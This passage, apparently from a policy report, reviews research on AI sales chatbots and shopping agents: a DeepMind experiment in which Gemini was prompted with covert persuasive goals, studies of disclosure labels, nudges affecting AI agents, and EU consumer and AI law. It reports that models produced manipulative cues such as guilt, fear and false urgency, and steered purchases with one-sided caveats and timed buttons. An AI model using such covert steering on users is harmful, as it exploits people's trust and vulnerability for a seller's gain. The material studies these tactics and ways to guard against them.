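Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both efficacy and propensity. They ran nine experiments on public policy, investment and health supplements, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They tested only one model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

Participants first stated a preference, such as how far they supported a policy. About a third then exchanged at least five rounds of messages with a model that had a covert goal and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques. Another third talked to a model that had the same goal but no instructions to use those techniques, and was told not to invent misinformation or deceive people. The control group turned over cards with written arguments that were also one-sided, so the comparison shows what a chatbot adds to one-sided text.

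In the finance experiments, 3,309 people believed they were testing an investment platform. They divided an imaginary sum (£1,000 in Britain) between two invented funds, aiming to make the most profit over five years. In the British and American version, one fund invested in 500 of the world's largest companies and might gain about 8 percent in a good year or lose 2 percent in a bad one. The other invested in young technology companies and might gain or lose 25 percent or more. Participants then received arguments for one of the funds, either from the chatbot or on the cards, and divided the money again.

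Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as "strengthened" if people who already leaned toward the promoted fund moved at least half of their remaining money into it, and as "flipped" if people who had favoured the other fund put most of their money into the promoted one. Afterwards, participants could ask to discuss their strategy with a professional adviser, and could stake a small bonus (£1 in Britain) on a supposed replay of past markets that would double it, halve it or leave it unchanged.

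| Outcome in finance | Cards | Chatbot with goal only | Chatbot with goal and techniques | Odds ratio, goal only | Odds ratio, goal and techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 16.8% | 41.7% | 49.1% | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) |
| Flipped belief | 35.2% | 62.3% | 65.1% | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) |
| Asked for an adviser | 17.0% | 19.2% | 19.7% | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) |
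| Staked the bonus | 52.1% | 59.9% | 62.3% | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |

The odds ratios compare each chatbot with the cards, and the brackets give the margin of error. Both chatbots clearly changed how people divided imaginary money. Their effect on the bonus was smaller and is harder to interpret. Participants staked the bonus on whatever mix of funds they had chosen, so the result would also count anyone who resisted the chatbot and then staked a pound on their own choice.

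A flipped belief was not necessarily a mistake either, because the descriptions did not give the chances of a good or bad year, so nobody could calculate which fund would earn more. The finance experiments show that the model can move people between investments, but unlike the fund experiment, they don't show that it made anyone worse off.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the model was most effective in finance, followed by public policy and then health. For strengthened beliefs, this ranking depends on the cards used for comparison. When instructed to use manipulative techniques, the model strengthened the beliefs of 59 percent of the relevant participants in health, 56 percent in policy and 49 percent in finance. Finance has the highest odds ratio despite having the lowest share because its cards strengthened the beliefs of only 17 percent of people, compared with 58 percent for the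 health cards, which showed invented customer reviews. For flipped beliefs, finance ranks first by both share and odds ratio.

In health, the model given only a goal did worse than the cards at strengthening people's preferences (odds ratio 0.73). Participants also found the health chatbots repetitive and less helpful. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's built-in safeguards on health topics may have made the conversations less engaging.

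Indian participants differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. For instance, they were more likely to commit bonus money in the policy and health experiments, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less often. But these comparisons pooled the experimental groups, and the policies and funds also varied by country, so they don't show whether the chatbot's advantage over the cards was larger or smaller in India. The differences are still a good reason to repeat the test in each country.

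### More manipulative techniques, little more success

For propensity, Akbulut and colleagues analysed only the policy conversations. They looked for eight techniques, which they call manipulative cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning an out-group
- casting doubt on other people and institutions
- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

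The model used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3 percent of its replies when the prompt asked for such cues, and in 8.8 percent when it had only a goal. A goal was therefore enough to produce some manipulative replies, even with a rule against deception.

Using cues more than three times as often made little difference to the results. In the policy experiments, the odds ratio for flipped beliefs was 2.10 when the prompt asked for cues and 1.83 when it didn't, a gap that chance could explain. The gaps for the other three outcomes were even smaller. In finance, asking for cues did strengthen more beliefs, but the researchers did not count how often the model used them there.

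People were less likely to change their beliefs or behaviour when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs when it maligned others or cast doubt on other sources. These are only correlations, and the model may have used fear or guilt because someone was already resisting. Still, the frequency of such cues did not consistently predict these changes, so a developer who reduces it can't assume that the model has become less persuasive.

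The list of cues also suits political argument better than shopping. The assistant that sold the €289 pushchair used one-sided caveats and a well-timed button but arguably none of the eight cues, so it would get a perfect score.

### A language model as judge

Checking thousands of replies by hand is slow, so Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to do it. The prompt for such a model contains the definition of a cue, a few labelled examples and the reply to be checked, and the model labels the reply as containing the cue or not. Researchers then have to check these labels against human ones.

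On clear examples that outside experts had labelled, the judge was right 94.8 percent of the time. Its precision (the share of its positive verdicts that were correct) was 92.8 percent, and its recall (the share of real cases it found) was 93.8 percent.

The judge did much worse on a harder set of replies. An earlier version had flagged all of them, so many were borderline and none were obviously innocent. On this set, the judge agreed with human labellers only 57 percent of the time, and its precision fell to 70 percent. But the human labels were also an uncertain standard. In a small sample, experts' agreement was 0.15 with the judge and −0.05 with lay people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge recognizes cues more reliably than lay people. Both figures are close to chance, though, so borderline replies may have no settled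 answer for a judge to learn.

The contrast between 8.8 and 30.3 percent is therefore more reliable than either figure alone, as long as the judge makes similar mistakes in both groups.

### Simulated users and matched profiles

Researchers can also replace the participants with language models. Akbulut and colleagues had models play users who knew a lot or a little about a policy and who resisted advice or tended to accept it. The judge found cues in 64.5 percent of replies when the prompt asked for them and in 22.3 percent when the model had only a goal, both more than double the rates with real people. The rate was 1.9 percent when the model was just helping a simulated user decide.

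The simulations ranked the conditions correctly but greatly overestimated how often people would encounter manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues think the main reason is that real and simulated participants behave differently in conversation. Simulations also allow harsher prompts than would be ethical with people, which may explain part of the gap. A simulated user has no savings to lose, so a change in its answers is poor evidence that a person would change their mind.

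Simulated users are more helpful for testing whether a chatbot treats some customers differently, since this requires only the chatbot's replies. An auditor could write two customer profiles that match in every detail but one, then have a simulated user with each profile ask the same questions. For example, both customers want a pushchair under €300 and live on the ground floor, but only one mentions being exhausted. The auditor would then compare which pushchair the chatbot recommends to each, which products get caveats and how soon the purchase button appears.

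An auditor can't conclude much from one pair of conversations, because a language model can give the same customer two different answers. The auditor has to repeat each conversation with fresh accounts and check whether the results differ between profiles by more than chance would produce. In the flight-booking tests, the figures were 64 percent for apparently rich customers and 49 percent for apparently poor ones. An auditor would need about 170 conversations per profile to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap that large.

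A test for manipulation that varies a detail about the customer should use one that doesn't affect which product suits them. The floor they live on is a poor choice, because a chatbot that recommends a lighter pushchair to someone on the fourth floor is being helpful. Exhaustion is a better choice, because a tired parent may want shorter answers but has no more use for the sponsored pushchair than a rested one.

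Long conversations are harder to match. If the chatbot asks one customer about storage space and the other about brakes, the auditor's prepared messages no longer fit both. The auditor can compare only the opening replies, or use a language model to generate the customers' messages, which may introduce other differences between the customers.

Matched profiles also can't reveal steering applied equally to every customer. A chatbot that pushed the €289 pushchair on everyone would pass the audit. To catch it, an auditor would have to keep the customer the same and change the product listings, which requires the shop's cooperation.

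## Do labels, warnings and shopping agents protect people?

Few buyers can audit a chatbot before a purchase. The usual remedy requires much less of buyers. The adviser discloses its interest in the sale, and the buyer allows for it. This works only if buyers can judge how much that interest has distorted the advice, if they can correct for the distortion, and if the disclosure itself does no harm. Experiments with human advisers have found problems with all three conditions.

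### Jars of coins

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had students guess the value of the coins in six jars. The guessers saw each jar for about ten seconds from a metre away. Advisers examined it closely and wrote down a suggested value. Guessers always earned more for accuracy, while some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. In one group, a note in large bold type under the advice told the guesser about this incentive. The jars held $18.16 on average, and Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives these results:

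| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accurate guesses | Paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Error of the guess | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

With disclosure, guessers moved further from the advice, but not far enough to offset the extra $4 that advisers had added. Their average guess came within two cents of the true average, but only by coincidence. People tend to underestimate coins in a jar, and the inflated advice pushed the average up to the right level while individual guesses missed by more. Guessers earned less, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

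Cain and colleagues suggest that the advisers may have exaggerated more to compensate for guessers discounting their advice. They also suggest that the advisers may have felt it was fair to mislead someone who had been warned.

In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore repeated the test with house prices in Pittsburgh, where guessers had better information of their own. Advisers paid for high guesses suggested $236,000 on average when their incentive was secret and $255,000 when they had to disclose it. Sunita Sah replicated this increase in exaggeration in 2019, but found "little or no support for effects on advisees", according to FORRT's entry on the original study in an atlas of replications. The evidence that disclosure can worsen advice is therefore stronger than the evidence that it leaves recipients poorer.

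There is no obvious reason why adding a label would make a language model exaggerate more if its system prompt stayed the same. In the e-book experiment, the models used nearly the same tactics with labels as without. But if labels reduced sales, the operator would have a reason to want more persuasive wording, and a bandit algorithm rewarded for purchases would shift toward wording that restored sales, even if nobody at the company decided to push harder.

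### Why a warning is hard to use

Information keeps some of its influence even when people know that it comes from a bad source. Cain's dissertation describes a small test in which 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States. They first saw a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some then read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. Something similar may have happened with the labelled e-books, because readers who have heard that a rival thriller drags in the middle don't forget this when they learn who sponsored the other book.

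Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) add in *The Limits of Transparency* that people can't discount advice properly unless they understand how a conflict of interest changes it. Investors in the fund experiment could hardly do this, because they didn't know which fund the bank preferred. A "Sponsored" tag at least identifies the product, but it doesn't show the buyer how much to discount the chatbot's praise.

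A disclosure can even increase some people's trust. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) found that readers trusted a blogger's expertise more when the blogger disclosed a conflict of interest, and that the post became more persuasive. The effect weakened when readers stopped to think about the disclosure. Like sponsored blog posts and other native advertising, a chatbot's sponsored recommendation imitates the content around it. In a few of the labelled e-book conversations, the chatbot exploited this reaction to disclosure by presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality.

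Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In experiments that Loewenstein and colleagues summarize, people chose between two rolls of a die for prizes. One roll was worth more than twice as much as the other on average, and about 92 percent of people in a pilot preferred it. Some advisers would win a prize only if the chooser took the worse roll. When advisers recommended the worse roll, 52 percent of choosers took it if they didn't know about the adviser's interest, and 81 percent took it if the adviser had disclosed it. Choosers who heard the disclosure trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt.

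People probably find it less awkward to turn down software than a person, so this pressure may be weaker with a chatbot. The pressure fell when an outside source told choosers about the conflict privately. A notice outside the chat might therefore work better than one in the chatbot's own friendly voice, but we can't tell from the labelled e-book group because it had only one kind of labelling.

### When disclosure does help

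Labels did help some e-book readers notice the promotion, with detection accuracy about twice as high as in the unlabelled persuasion group. People might learn to use such labels with practice. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study in which many rounds of feedback seemed to teach people how to respond to disclosures, although three rounds did not help the students guessing the value of coins. Someone who orders groceries through the same chatbot every week gets plenty of feedback, at least on products whose quality is easy to judge, but a person buying a first pushchair gets almost none.

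A stronger argument for disclosure is that it can change what advisers agree to. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) used a grid of 900 dots, some of them filled. Advisers knew how many were filled, but the people they advised saw only nine dots. When advisers could not avoid the conflict of interest, disclosure backfired again, and their advice was too high by an average of 92 dots with disclosure, compared with 29 without it.

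In the next experiment, advisers chose whether to earn $5 if the other person's estimate was accurate or $10 if it was at least 100 too high. Without disclosure, 63 percent chose the $10 option, which gave them a conflict of interest, compared with 33 percent of those who would have to disclose it. With disclosure, the share of people who got the answer right rose from 14 to 35 percent. In a third experiment, the share of advisers who accepted the conflict fell from 39 to 16 percent when disclosure was mandatory, and to 23 percent when it was voluntary but the other person would learn if the adviser refused to disclose.

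Cain and Banker (2020) object in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that laboratory experiments in which disclosure works often make the adviser's lying unrealistically obvious. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the result on avoidable conflicts, because people benefited mainly from advisers refusing the conflict. Professional standards may have a similar effect. Sah reports in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* that disclosure typically makes the advice of real financial and medical advisers less biased, perhaps because it reminds them to put clients first.

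This suggests that labels on chatbots will help most where the operator can refuse the sponsor. The operator of a general-purpose assistant can turn down a pushchair manufacturer's money to avoid printing "Sponsored" beside the assistant's advice, though it would give up far more than the few dollars at stake in the experiments. A bank that runs its own chatbot can't remove the conflict of interest this way, because it has no outside sponsor to refuse.

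### Safeguards that don't depend on the buyer noticing

Most of the alternatives to labels have no direct test with people who are buying something on a chatbot's advice.

| Safeguard | Tested on chatbot users' choices? | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping promotion out of recommendations | Indirectly | Two groups in the e-book experiment |
| A second model that flags biased wording | No | Models can find the biased wording |
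| Audits of system prompts | No | Models respond differently to the same prompt |
| A waiting period before purchase | No | Dice experiments with human advisers |
| A duty of loyalty to the user | No | Instructions to put the customer first |

Separating promotion from recommendation is the protection with the best evidence, although the e-book experiment was not designed to test it. Position alone had little effect in that experiment, so a rule that let sponsors pay for a product's position but not for the model to argue for it would have prevented most of the steering. The rule would also have to cover the operator's own interests, or a shop could still tell its chatbot to favour the products with the highest profit margin.

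A second model could read the conversation and warn the buyer. The models that coded the e-book descriptions reliably found one-sided caveats and flat descriptions, so detection seems feasible. It is less certain that a warning would change what people buy. Loewenstein and colleagues found that a second opinion helped people discount biased advice only when they got both opinions at once, knew which adviser was biased and which was not, and could see that the biased advice was clearly slanted. The last condition is hard to meet when every sentence is true. A warning might meet it by giving specifics, such as that four of the five pushchairs got a caveat and the sponsored one didn't.

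Auditors who read the system prompt would find an instruction to promote the €289 pushchair. But they also have to run the chatbot, because the same prompt can produce very different behaviour in different models, as it did in the flight-booking tests.

In the dice experiments, people followed bad advice less often when they had a cooling-off period or could choose in private. A day's delay might well help the exhausted parent, since the purchase button worked by exploiting tiredness. It would help less when someone believes a false comparison, because that belief may be just as strong the next day.

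Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, propose giving AI agents the duty of loyalty that human agents such as estate agents and lawyers already have. An assistant that books a holiday would have to find the cheapest flight that meets the traveller's criteria, whatever commission another airline offered. They cite Walmart's chief executive, who said that shoppers who used the company's assistant, Sparky, spent roughly 35 percent more than those who didn't. That figure doesn't show that Sparky caused the extra spending, because people with long shopping lists may be more likely to use it.

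The closest test of loyalty comes from the flight-booking experiments, in which researchers told models to consider only the customer's interests. This instruction helped with many models but backfired with two. A legal duty of loyalty would at least make the company responsible for such a failure. The duty would be easy to enforce when the goal is the cheapest suitable flight, but much harder for pushchairs, because reasonable advisers could disagree about which one is best.

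### Sending an agent to shop

Buyers could also avoid the shop's chatbot by sending their own AI agent. Owens and Law report that in May 2026 Google announced updates to a protocol that lets agents complete purchases by themselves. Such an agent doesn't get tired and can read every listing. But it still shops on pages that sellers designed, and many models respond to that design more strongly than people do.

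Cherep and colleagues had 14 models play the basket game described earlier, usually for 300 to 340 rounds per type of nudge, and compared them with people who had played it. Many models accepted almost every default and followed random suggestions too readily. When a suggestion came after the player's first choice, people took it 25 percent of the time, while many models took it between 42 and 77 percent of the time. Two others took it only 7 and 13 percent of the time.

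The researchers also highlighted one row of the table by making its cells cheaper to uncover. When another row held more valuable information, people started with the highlighted row 57 percent of the time, GPT-4o 83 percent, GPT-5 Mini 95 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro 100 percent. The models remained oversensitive even when asked to reason step by step or shown examples of human play.

A buyer who looked only at results could miss this. Nearly all the models earned 175 to 179 points when offered a default, about the same as people, because the default was usually a decent basket. With random suggestions, most models earned 137 to 166 points, while people earned 171 to 174. A shop that set its defaults for profit could do more damage than the random suggestions did.

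The strongest reasoning models did not differ significantly from people on any of these nudges, but this depended on how much reasoning they did. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 accepted 99 percent of defaults and 64 percent of early suggestions, while people accepted 35 percent of early suggestions. In the default game, low reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal reasoning, and medium reasoning cost about 100 times as much. A company that offers a free shopping agent therefore has an incentive to limit how much the agent reasons.

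Agents also respond strongly to nudges in shops more realistic than the basket game. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models choose between pairs of products in an online shop, in more than 80,000 trials. Nudges such as "This product is a best seller!" changed people's choices by about 10 percentage points and price changed them by about 9, while some effects on agents exceeded 90 points. Extreme sensitivity to price is easier to defend than sensitivity to slogans, because if a buyer has stated no preferences, an agent that always picks the cheaper of two similar products serves them rather well.

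More reasoning doesn't protect agents against every kind of nudge. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 agents running on six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to a simulated grocery shop. Each agent chose one of two products in six categories. Without a nudge, they picked the target product about half the time. When the shop had preselected it, they kept it 92 percent of the time without reasoning and 86 percent with a high level of reasoning. When the shop presented it as having the highest customer satisfaction, they chose it 96 percent of the time without reasoning and 98 percent with a high level of reasoning. Customer satisfaction is a sensible reason to choose a product, so the second result isn't necessarily a mistake, but it does mean that a false claim about satisfaction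 would be very effective.

### What a slogan is worth

Once a model almost always chooses the product with a slogan, the success rate no longer shows how strong the slogan is. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, solved this by raising that product's price until the model chose it half the time. In the choice formula used earlier, if the slogan adds *c* to a product's score and each 1 percent price increase subtracts *b*, a price increase of *c*/*b* percent cancels the slogan's effect.

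When prices were equal, six of the tested cues each won at least 95 percent of choices, but the price increases that cancelled them ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent, or $1.60 to $21.40 on $100 headphones. One of the most valuable cues added no information. It described one product as "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and its rival as "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", which amount to the same return rate. The full set of cues ran only on GPT-4o, an old model, so the amounts may not apply to current agents. A buyer's organization could still use the method to compare current agents in terms that anyone can understand.

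Sellers may already be adapting to shopping agents, as the Etsy listings described earlier suggest. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* also reports that listings whose text was more predictive of an AI agent's decision had more reviews, a proxy for sales, after ChatGPT's release but not before. The predicted decision may be to reject the product, so this doesn't prove that sellers are tricking agents. More successful sellers may just write clearer descriptions. But if certain phrases do make agents more likely to choose a product, sellers have a strong incentive to find them, and agents would need retesting as those phrases change.

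## What does European Union law forbid?

Sellers can adjust to labels and shopping agents, so buyers also depend on what the law forbids. The European Union has no law specifically for sales chatbots. The shop that promotes the €289 pushchair must comply with a 2005 consumer directive, and possibly with newer laws on AI, online platforms and personal data. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the directive.

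Four features of the pushchair conversation could matter legally: the manufacturer's hidden payment, the true caveats given only about rival products, the purchase button shown after the parent admits to being exhausted, and the due date stored in the assistant's memory.

### The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive

The directive applies to any business that targets consumers in the EU, wherever the business is. The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes the directive as a "general safety net" because it covers unfair practices of every kind before, during and after a sale. Even one private conversation can count as a commercial practice. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that a cable company had engaged in one when it gave a single customer wrong information.

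Most of the directive's rules depend on the "transactional decision", which is a consumer's decision about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for or keep a product. A practice is generally unfair only if it is likely to make the average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Because the effect only has to be likely, an authority doesn't have to prove what this particular parent would have bought. An experiment that compares steered shoppers with unsteered ones, like the e-book study, would be relevant evidence.

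EU law describes the average consumer as "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", which suggests someone not easily swayed by a chatbot's praise for a product. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court accepted that cognitive biases can impair this consumer's decisions. But it also held that a bank does not always act aggressively when it offers a loan and an unrelated insurance policy at the same time, even though customers may see the two as linked. Evidence that framing influences consumers is therefore not enough to show that it is unlawful.

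The hidden payment is the hardest part of the shop's conduct to defend. The directive blacklists some practices as unfair in all circumstances, and since 2022 these have included providing search results without clearly disclosing paid advertising or payment for a higher ranking. "Ranking" means the relative prominence of products, whatever technology produces it, and a request for a pushchair under €300 looks much like a search query. The shop could argue that the manufacturer paid for a warmer description, not a higher position.

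That reply would probably fail, because the directive also forbids misleading omissions. A business must not hide information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision, or conceal the commercial intent of what it says. The parent knows that the shop wants to sell pushchairs, but not that a manufacturer is paying the shop to sell this one.

The shop can satisfy both rules by adding a clear "Sponsored" tag, although most of the persuasive effect remained despite labels in the e-book experiment. The one-sided caveats would also remain, and they are harder to challenge. Under Article 6, correct information can still mislead if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer about, for example, a product's main characteristics. If the sponsored €289 pushchair has the same stiff brake that the assistant criticized in its rival, the comparison creates a false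 impression even though every sentence is true, and Article 6 should apply. If its brake is fine and its real fault is being overpriced, the case is much weaker, because no general rule requires a shop to criticize all its products equally.

The button might be an aggressive practice, which requires harassment, coercion or undue influence. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure, and an offer to settle the matter right now is fairly mild pressure. The parent's best argument is Article 9(c), under which courts consider whether a business exploited a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgement". The business must also have been aware of that circumstance. The chatbot received the message about exhaustion, but perhaps no employee did, and the directive was written long before it could matter which of them received it.

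The directive doesn't generally require proof that a business meant to mislead anyone, so it can cover a sales tactic that a model picks up without anyone at the shop requesting it. It is harder to apply when an ordinary model favours expensive brands, as may have happened in the clothes-shopping experiment, because there is no payment to disclose and the descriptions may be accurate. Marketplaces and comparison sites must explain the main criteria behind their rankings, but a shop that searches only its own stock doesn't have to.

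### The AI Act and "significant harm"

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has prohibited two forms of manipulation, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. The law firm Goodwin (2025) noted that chatbots otherwise face minimal obligations under the Act. An authority must establish all four elements of the first prohibition, Article 5(1)(a).

| Element of Article 5(1)(a) | The pushchair assistant |
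|---|---|
| Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Arguable, given the selective caveats and the timing of the button |
| The aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | Arguable |
| A decision the person would not otherwise have taken | Likely for some parents |
| Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Probably not |

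The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret "purposefully" broadly enough to include systems that learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. They exclude lawful persuasion, such as a transparent recommendation based on the user's own preferences.

The pushchair case depends on the last element, significant harm. According to the guidelines, this harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and authorities should consider how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it can be undone. Overpaying by €60 would be annoying for the parent but not severe, and EU law gives online shoppers 14 days to return most purchases.

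An authority could try to add up the losses, because Article 5(1)(a) also covers significant harm to a group. If 20,000 parents each overpay by €60, together they lose €1.2 million. The guidelines' references to scale and cumulative effects support this argument, but the Act sets no threshold. A bank's chatbot that steered customers into a dominated pension fund would be easier to prosecute, because each customer could lose far more than €60.

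Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation", but only where significant harm is likely. Under the guidelines, a temporary situation such as heavy debt can qualify, but loneliness does not, because anyone can experience it. Tiredness would presumably be excluded for the same reason.

The payday-loan test fits the AI Act's prohibitions much better, because the guidelines give the example of an algorithm that targets people in dire financial situations with predatory financial products. The Act therefore covers some of the worst sales chatbots but not ordinary ones.

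### Platforms and personal data

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It applies only to online platforms, which store information from their users and disseminate it to the public. A marketplace such as Etsy does this, but a shop that sells its own stock generally doesn't.

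A chatbot's private answers are not dissemination to the public either, so a general-purpose assistant is hard to classify as a platform. Its web search might count as a search engine, which the Act also regulates. If the service is large enough, its provider could then have to assess its risks, but Article 25 would still not apply.

Even for platforms, Article 25 leaves out many practices because it excludes those that already fall under the 2005 directive or the EU's data protection law, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out. A marketplace's chatbot that steers a consumer toward a purchase would usually fall under the directive, so the rules on omissions and aggressive practices would apply instead.

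The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to the assistant's memory. The due date probably counts as health data, because it reveals a pregnancy. The shop would then normally need explicit consent to use it for sales, and agreeing to an assistant that remembers past chats may not be specific enough. Customers can also object to profiling for direct marketing, and the shop must then stop. But the shop doesn't need a profile to promote one pushchair to everyone, or to show a button in response to a remark about exhaustion in the same conversation.

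### Proving what one parent saw

The parent's conversation is harder to document than a misleading billboard. It happened once, and another customer who asks the same question may get different caveats. The shop has the transcript, the system prompt and the sales figures, while the parent may have only a few screenshots.

The GDPR gives the parent a right to a copy of their personal data, which should include the messages. The parent won't normally get the system prompt or other customers' conversations this way, and can't show without them that the caveats depended on the company's financial interest. National consumer authorities can demand documents and make test purchases under a false identity, so they are better placed to run the matched-profile audits described earlier.

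The directive already lets courts require a business to prove its factual claims. That power is little use when nobody disputes that the rival's brake is stiff. A stronger rule would make the shop prove that its chatbot had treated the customer fairly. Before the Commission published its proposal, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) opposed reversing the burden of proof, arguing that companies would comply too defensively. That is a real drawback, since a cautious shop might make its chatbot read out product sheets. But the case for reversal is unusually strong for personalized conversations, because the business holds almost all the evidence.

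Few cases under these consumer rules have involved chatbots. In one, Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened proceedings in June 2025 against the Chinese company DeepSeek over whether it had warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent information. The authority later accepted the company's commitments to improve the warnings. The case shows that the directive applies to chatbots, but not how a court would treat true statements with a biased emphasis.

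### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission's proposal, COM(2026) 1100, would carry over the substance of the 2005 directive into a regulation, which applies directly in all 27 member states. It would also add a chapter of nearly twenty new obligations, and any breach of these would automatically be unfair. Before it becomes law, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to agree on a text. Goodwin estimated in 2025 that the regulation could enter into force by late 2027. Its rules would apply 12 months later, so the pushchair shop probably has until late 2028 to comply with them.

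Article 10 would close most of the gap in the Digital Services Act. It would forbid any trader to design, organize or operate an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distorts their economic behaviour. It would cover the pushchair shop even though the shop is not a platform.

The button is plainly part of an interface, but the caveats are less clearly so, because they are sentences a model wrote, not elements a designer placed on a screen. *Explaining dark pattern* (Rijo, 2026) argues that the manipulation in a dark pattern lies in the structure of the screen, even when every price and disclosure on it is accurate. In a chatbot, much of that structure is text, and a trader who runs the chatbot is arguably "operating" the interface. If courts accept this, Article 10 would be the first of these rules to address biased emphasis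 directly. Courts would still have to decide when emphasis becomes manipulation, which philosophers have not settled.

With a blacklist, they would not have to answer that question in clear cases. Dolejš counts 62 practices on the proposed list, ten of them dark patterns, in the Czech trade magazine article *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. The dark patterns include creating an impression of scarcity, presenting refusal as the wrong choice, and making a highlighted option look like the only one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, also lists pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups.

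The pushchair assistant does none of these things. If the parent refused and the assistant kept asking, it could fall under the ban on repeated attempts to reverse a decision. Otherwise the blacklist doesn't cover it, which is unsurprising because the list grew out of experience with web pages. The Commission could add new patterns without asking Parliament for a new law. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this power in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* and want it to cover the whole blacklist, including offline practices.

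### Would exhaustion count?

When a practice targets vulnerable consumers, authorities can judge it from their viewpoint, which makes it easier to show that it is unfair. The proposal changes which consumers count as vulnerable.

| Rule | Relevant vulnerability | The exhausted parent |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 directive, Article 5(3) | Mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity | Probably not |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation | Probably not |
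| Digital Fairness Act, Article 5(3) | Disability, age, credulity, or a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair judgement | Possibly |

Under the new wording, as Sibony and colleagues read it, people can be vulnerable because of their personal circumstances as well as because they belong to a category. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the digital-rights network EDRi, is more critical, complaining in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that being vulnerable is apparently "no longer enough", although exhaustion, loneliness or money worries can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure.

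The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the new words come from the existing rule on aggressive practices, so the Commission has used a test for serious cases to define vulnerability in general. Weeks without sleep before a birth might meet that test and a bad day at work surely wouldn't, but a chatbot can respond to either. Before the Commission published its text, the consumer organization BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) had recommended changing the definition of the average consumer to reflect that everyone can be vulnerable online. The parent then wouldn't need to prove a grave circumstance.

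Two further articles would limit personalization. Article 12 would forbid advertising that uses profiling based on sensitive data, such as health data, or that targets people the trader knows with reasonable certainty to be minors. It could stop the shop from using the due date to target the parent with the sponsored pushchair, if the paid recommendation counts as an advertisement. It would not stop the shop from exploiting exhaustion more generally. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a wider ban on advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 omits it.

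Article 13 would forbid harmful personalized prices for minors and vulnerable consumers when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that they belong to one of these groups. The pushchair costs €289 for everyone, so this article doesn't apply. A chatbot can still lead one customer to pay more than another by recommending a more expensive product, as the flight-booking models did with customers who seemed rich. Neither article requires companies to collect more data to find out who is vulnerable. This protects privacy but also gives companies an incentive not to ask.

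### Shopping agents under the proposal

The newest rules, in Articles 26 and 27, cover automated systems that conclude contracts on a consumer's behalf. According to Dolejš, the definition covers software that can decide and act with legal effect without human intervention, whether or not it meets the AI Act's definition of AI. It could include a simple tool that reorders printer ink under fixed rules, or an agent whose user approves every purchase.

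When first using such an agent, the consumer would have to choose one of three settings: approve every contract, approve only certain kinds (for example, those above a maximum price), or approve none. They could change the setting at any time. An agent that asks for approval would first have to give the price and the seller's identity.

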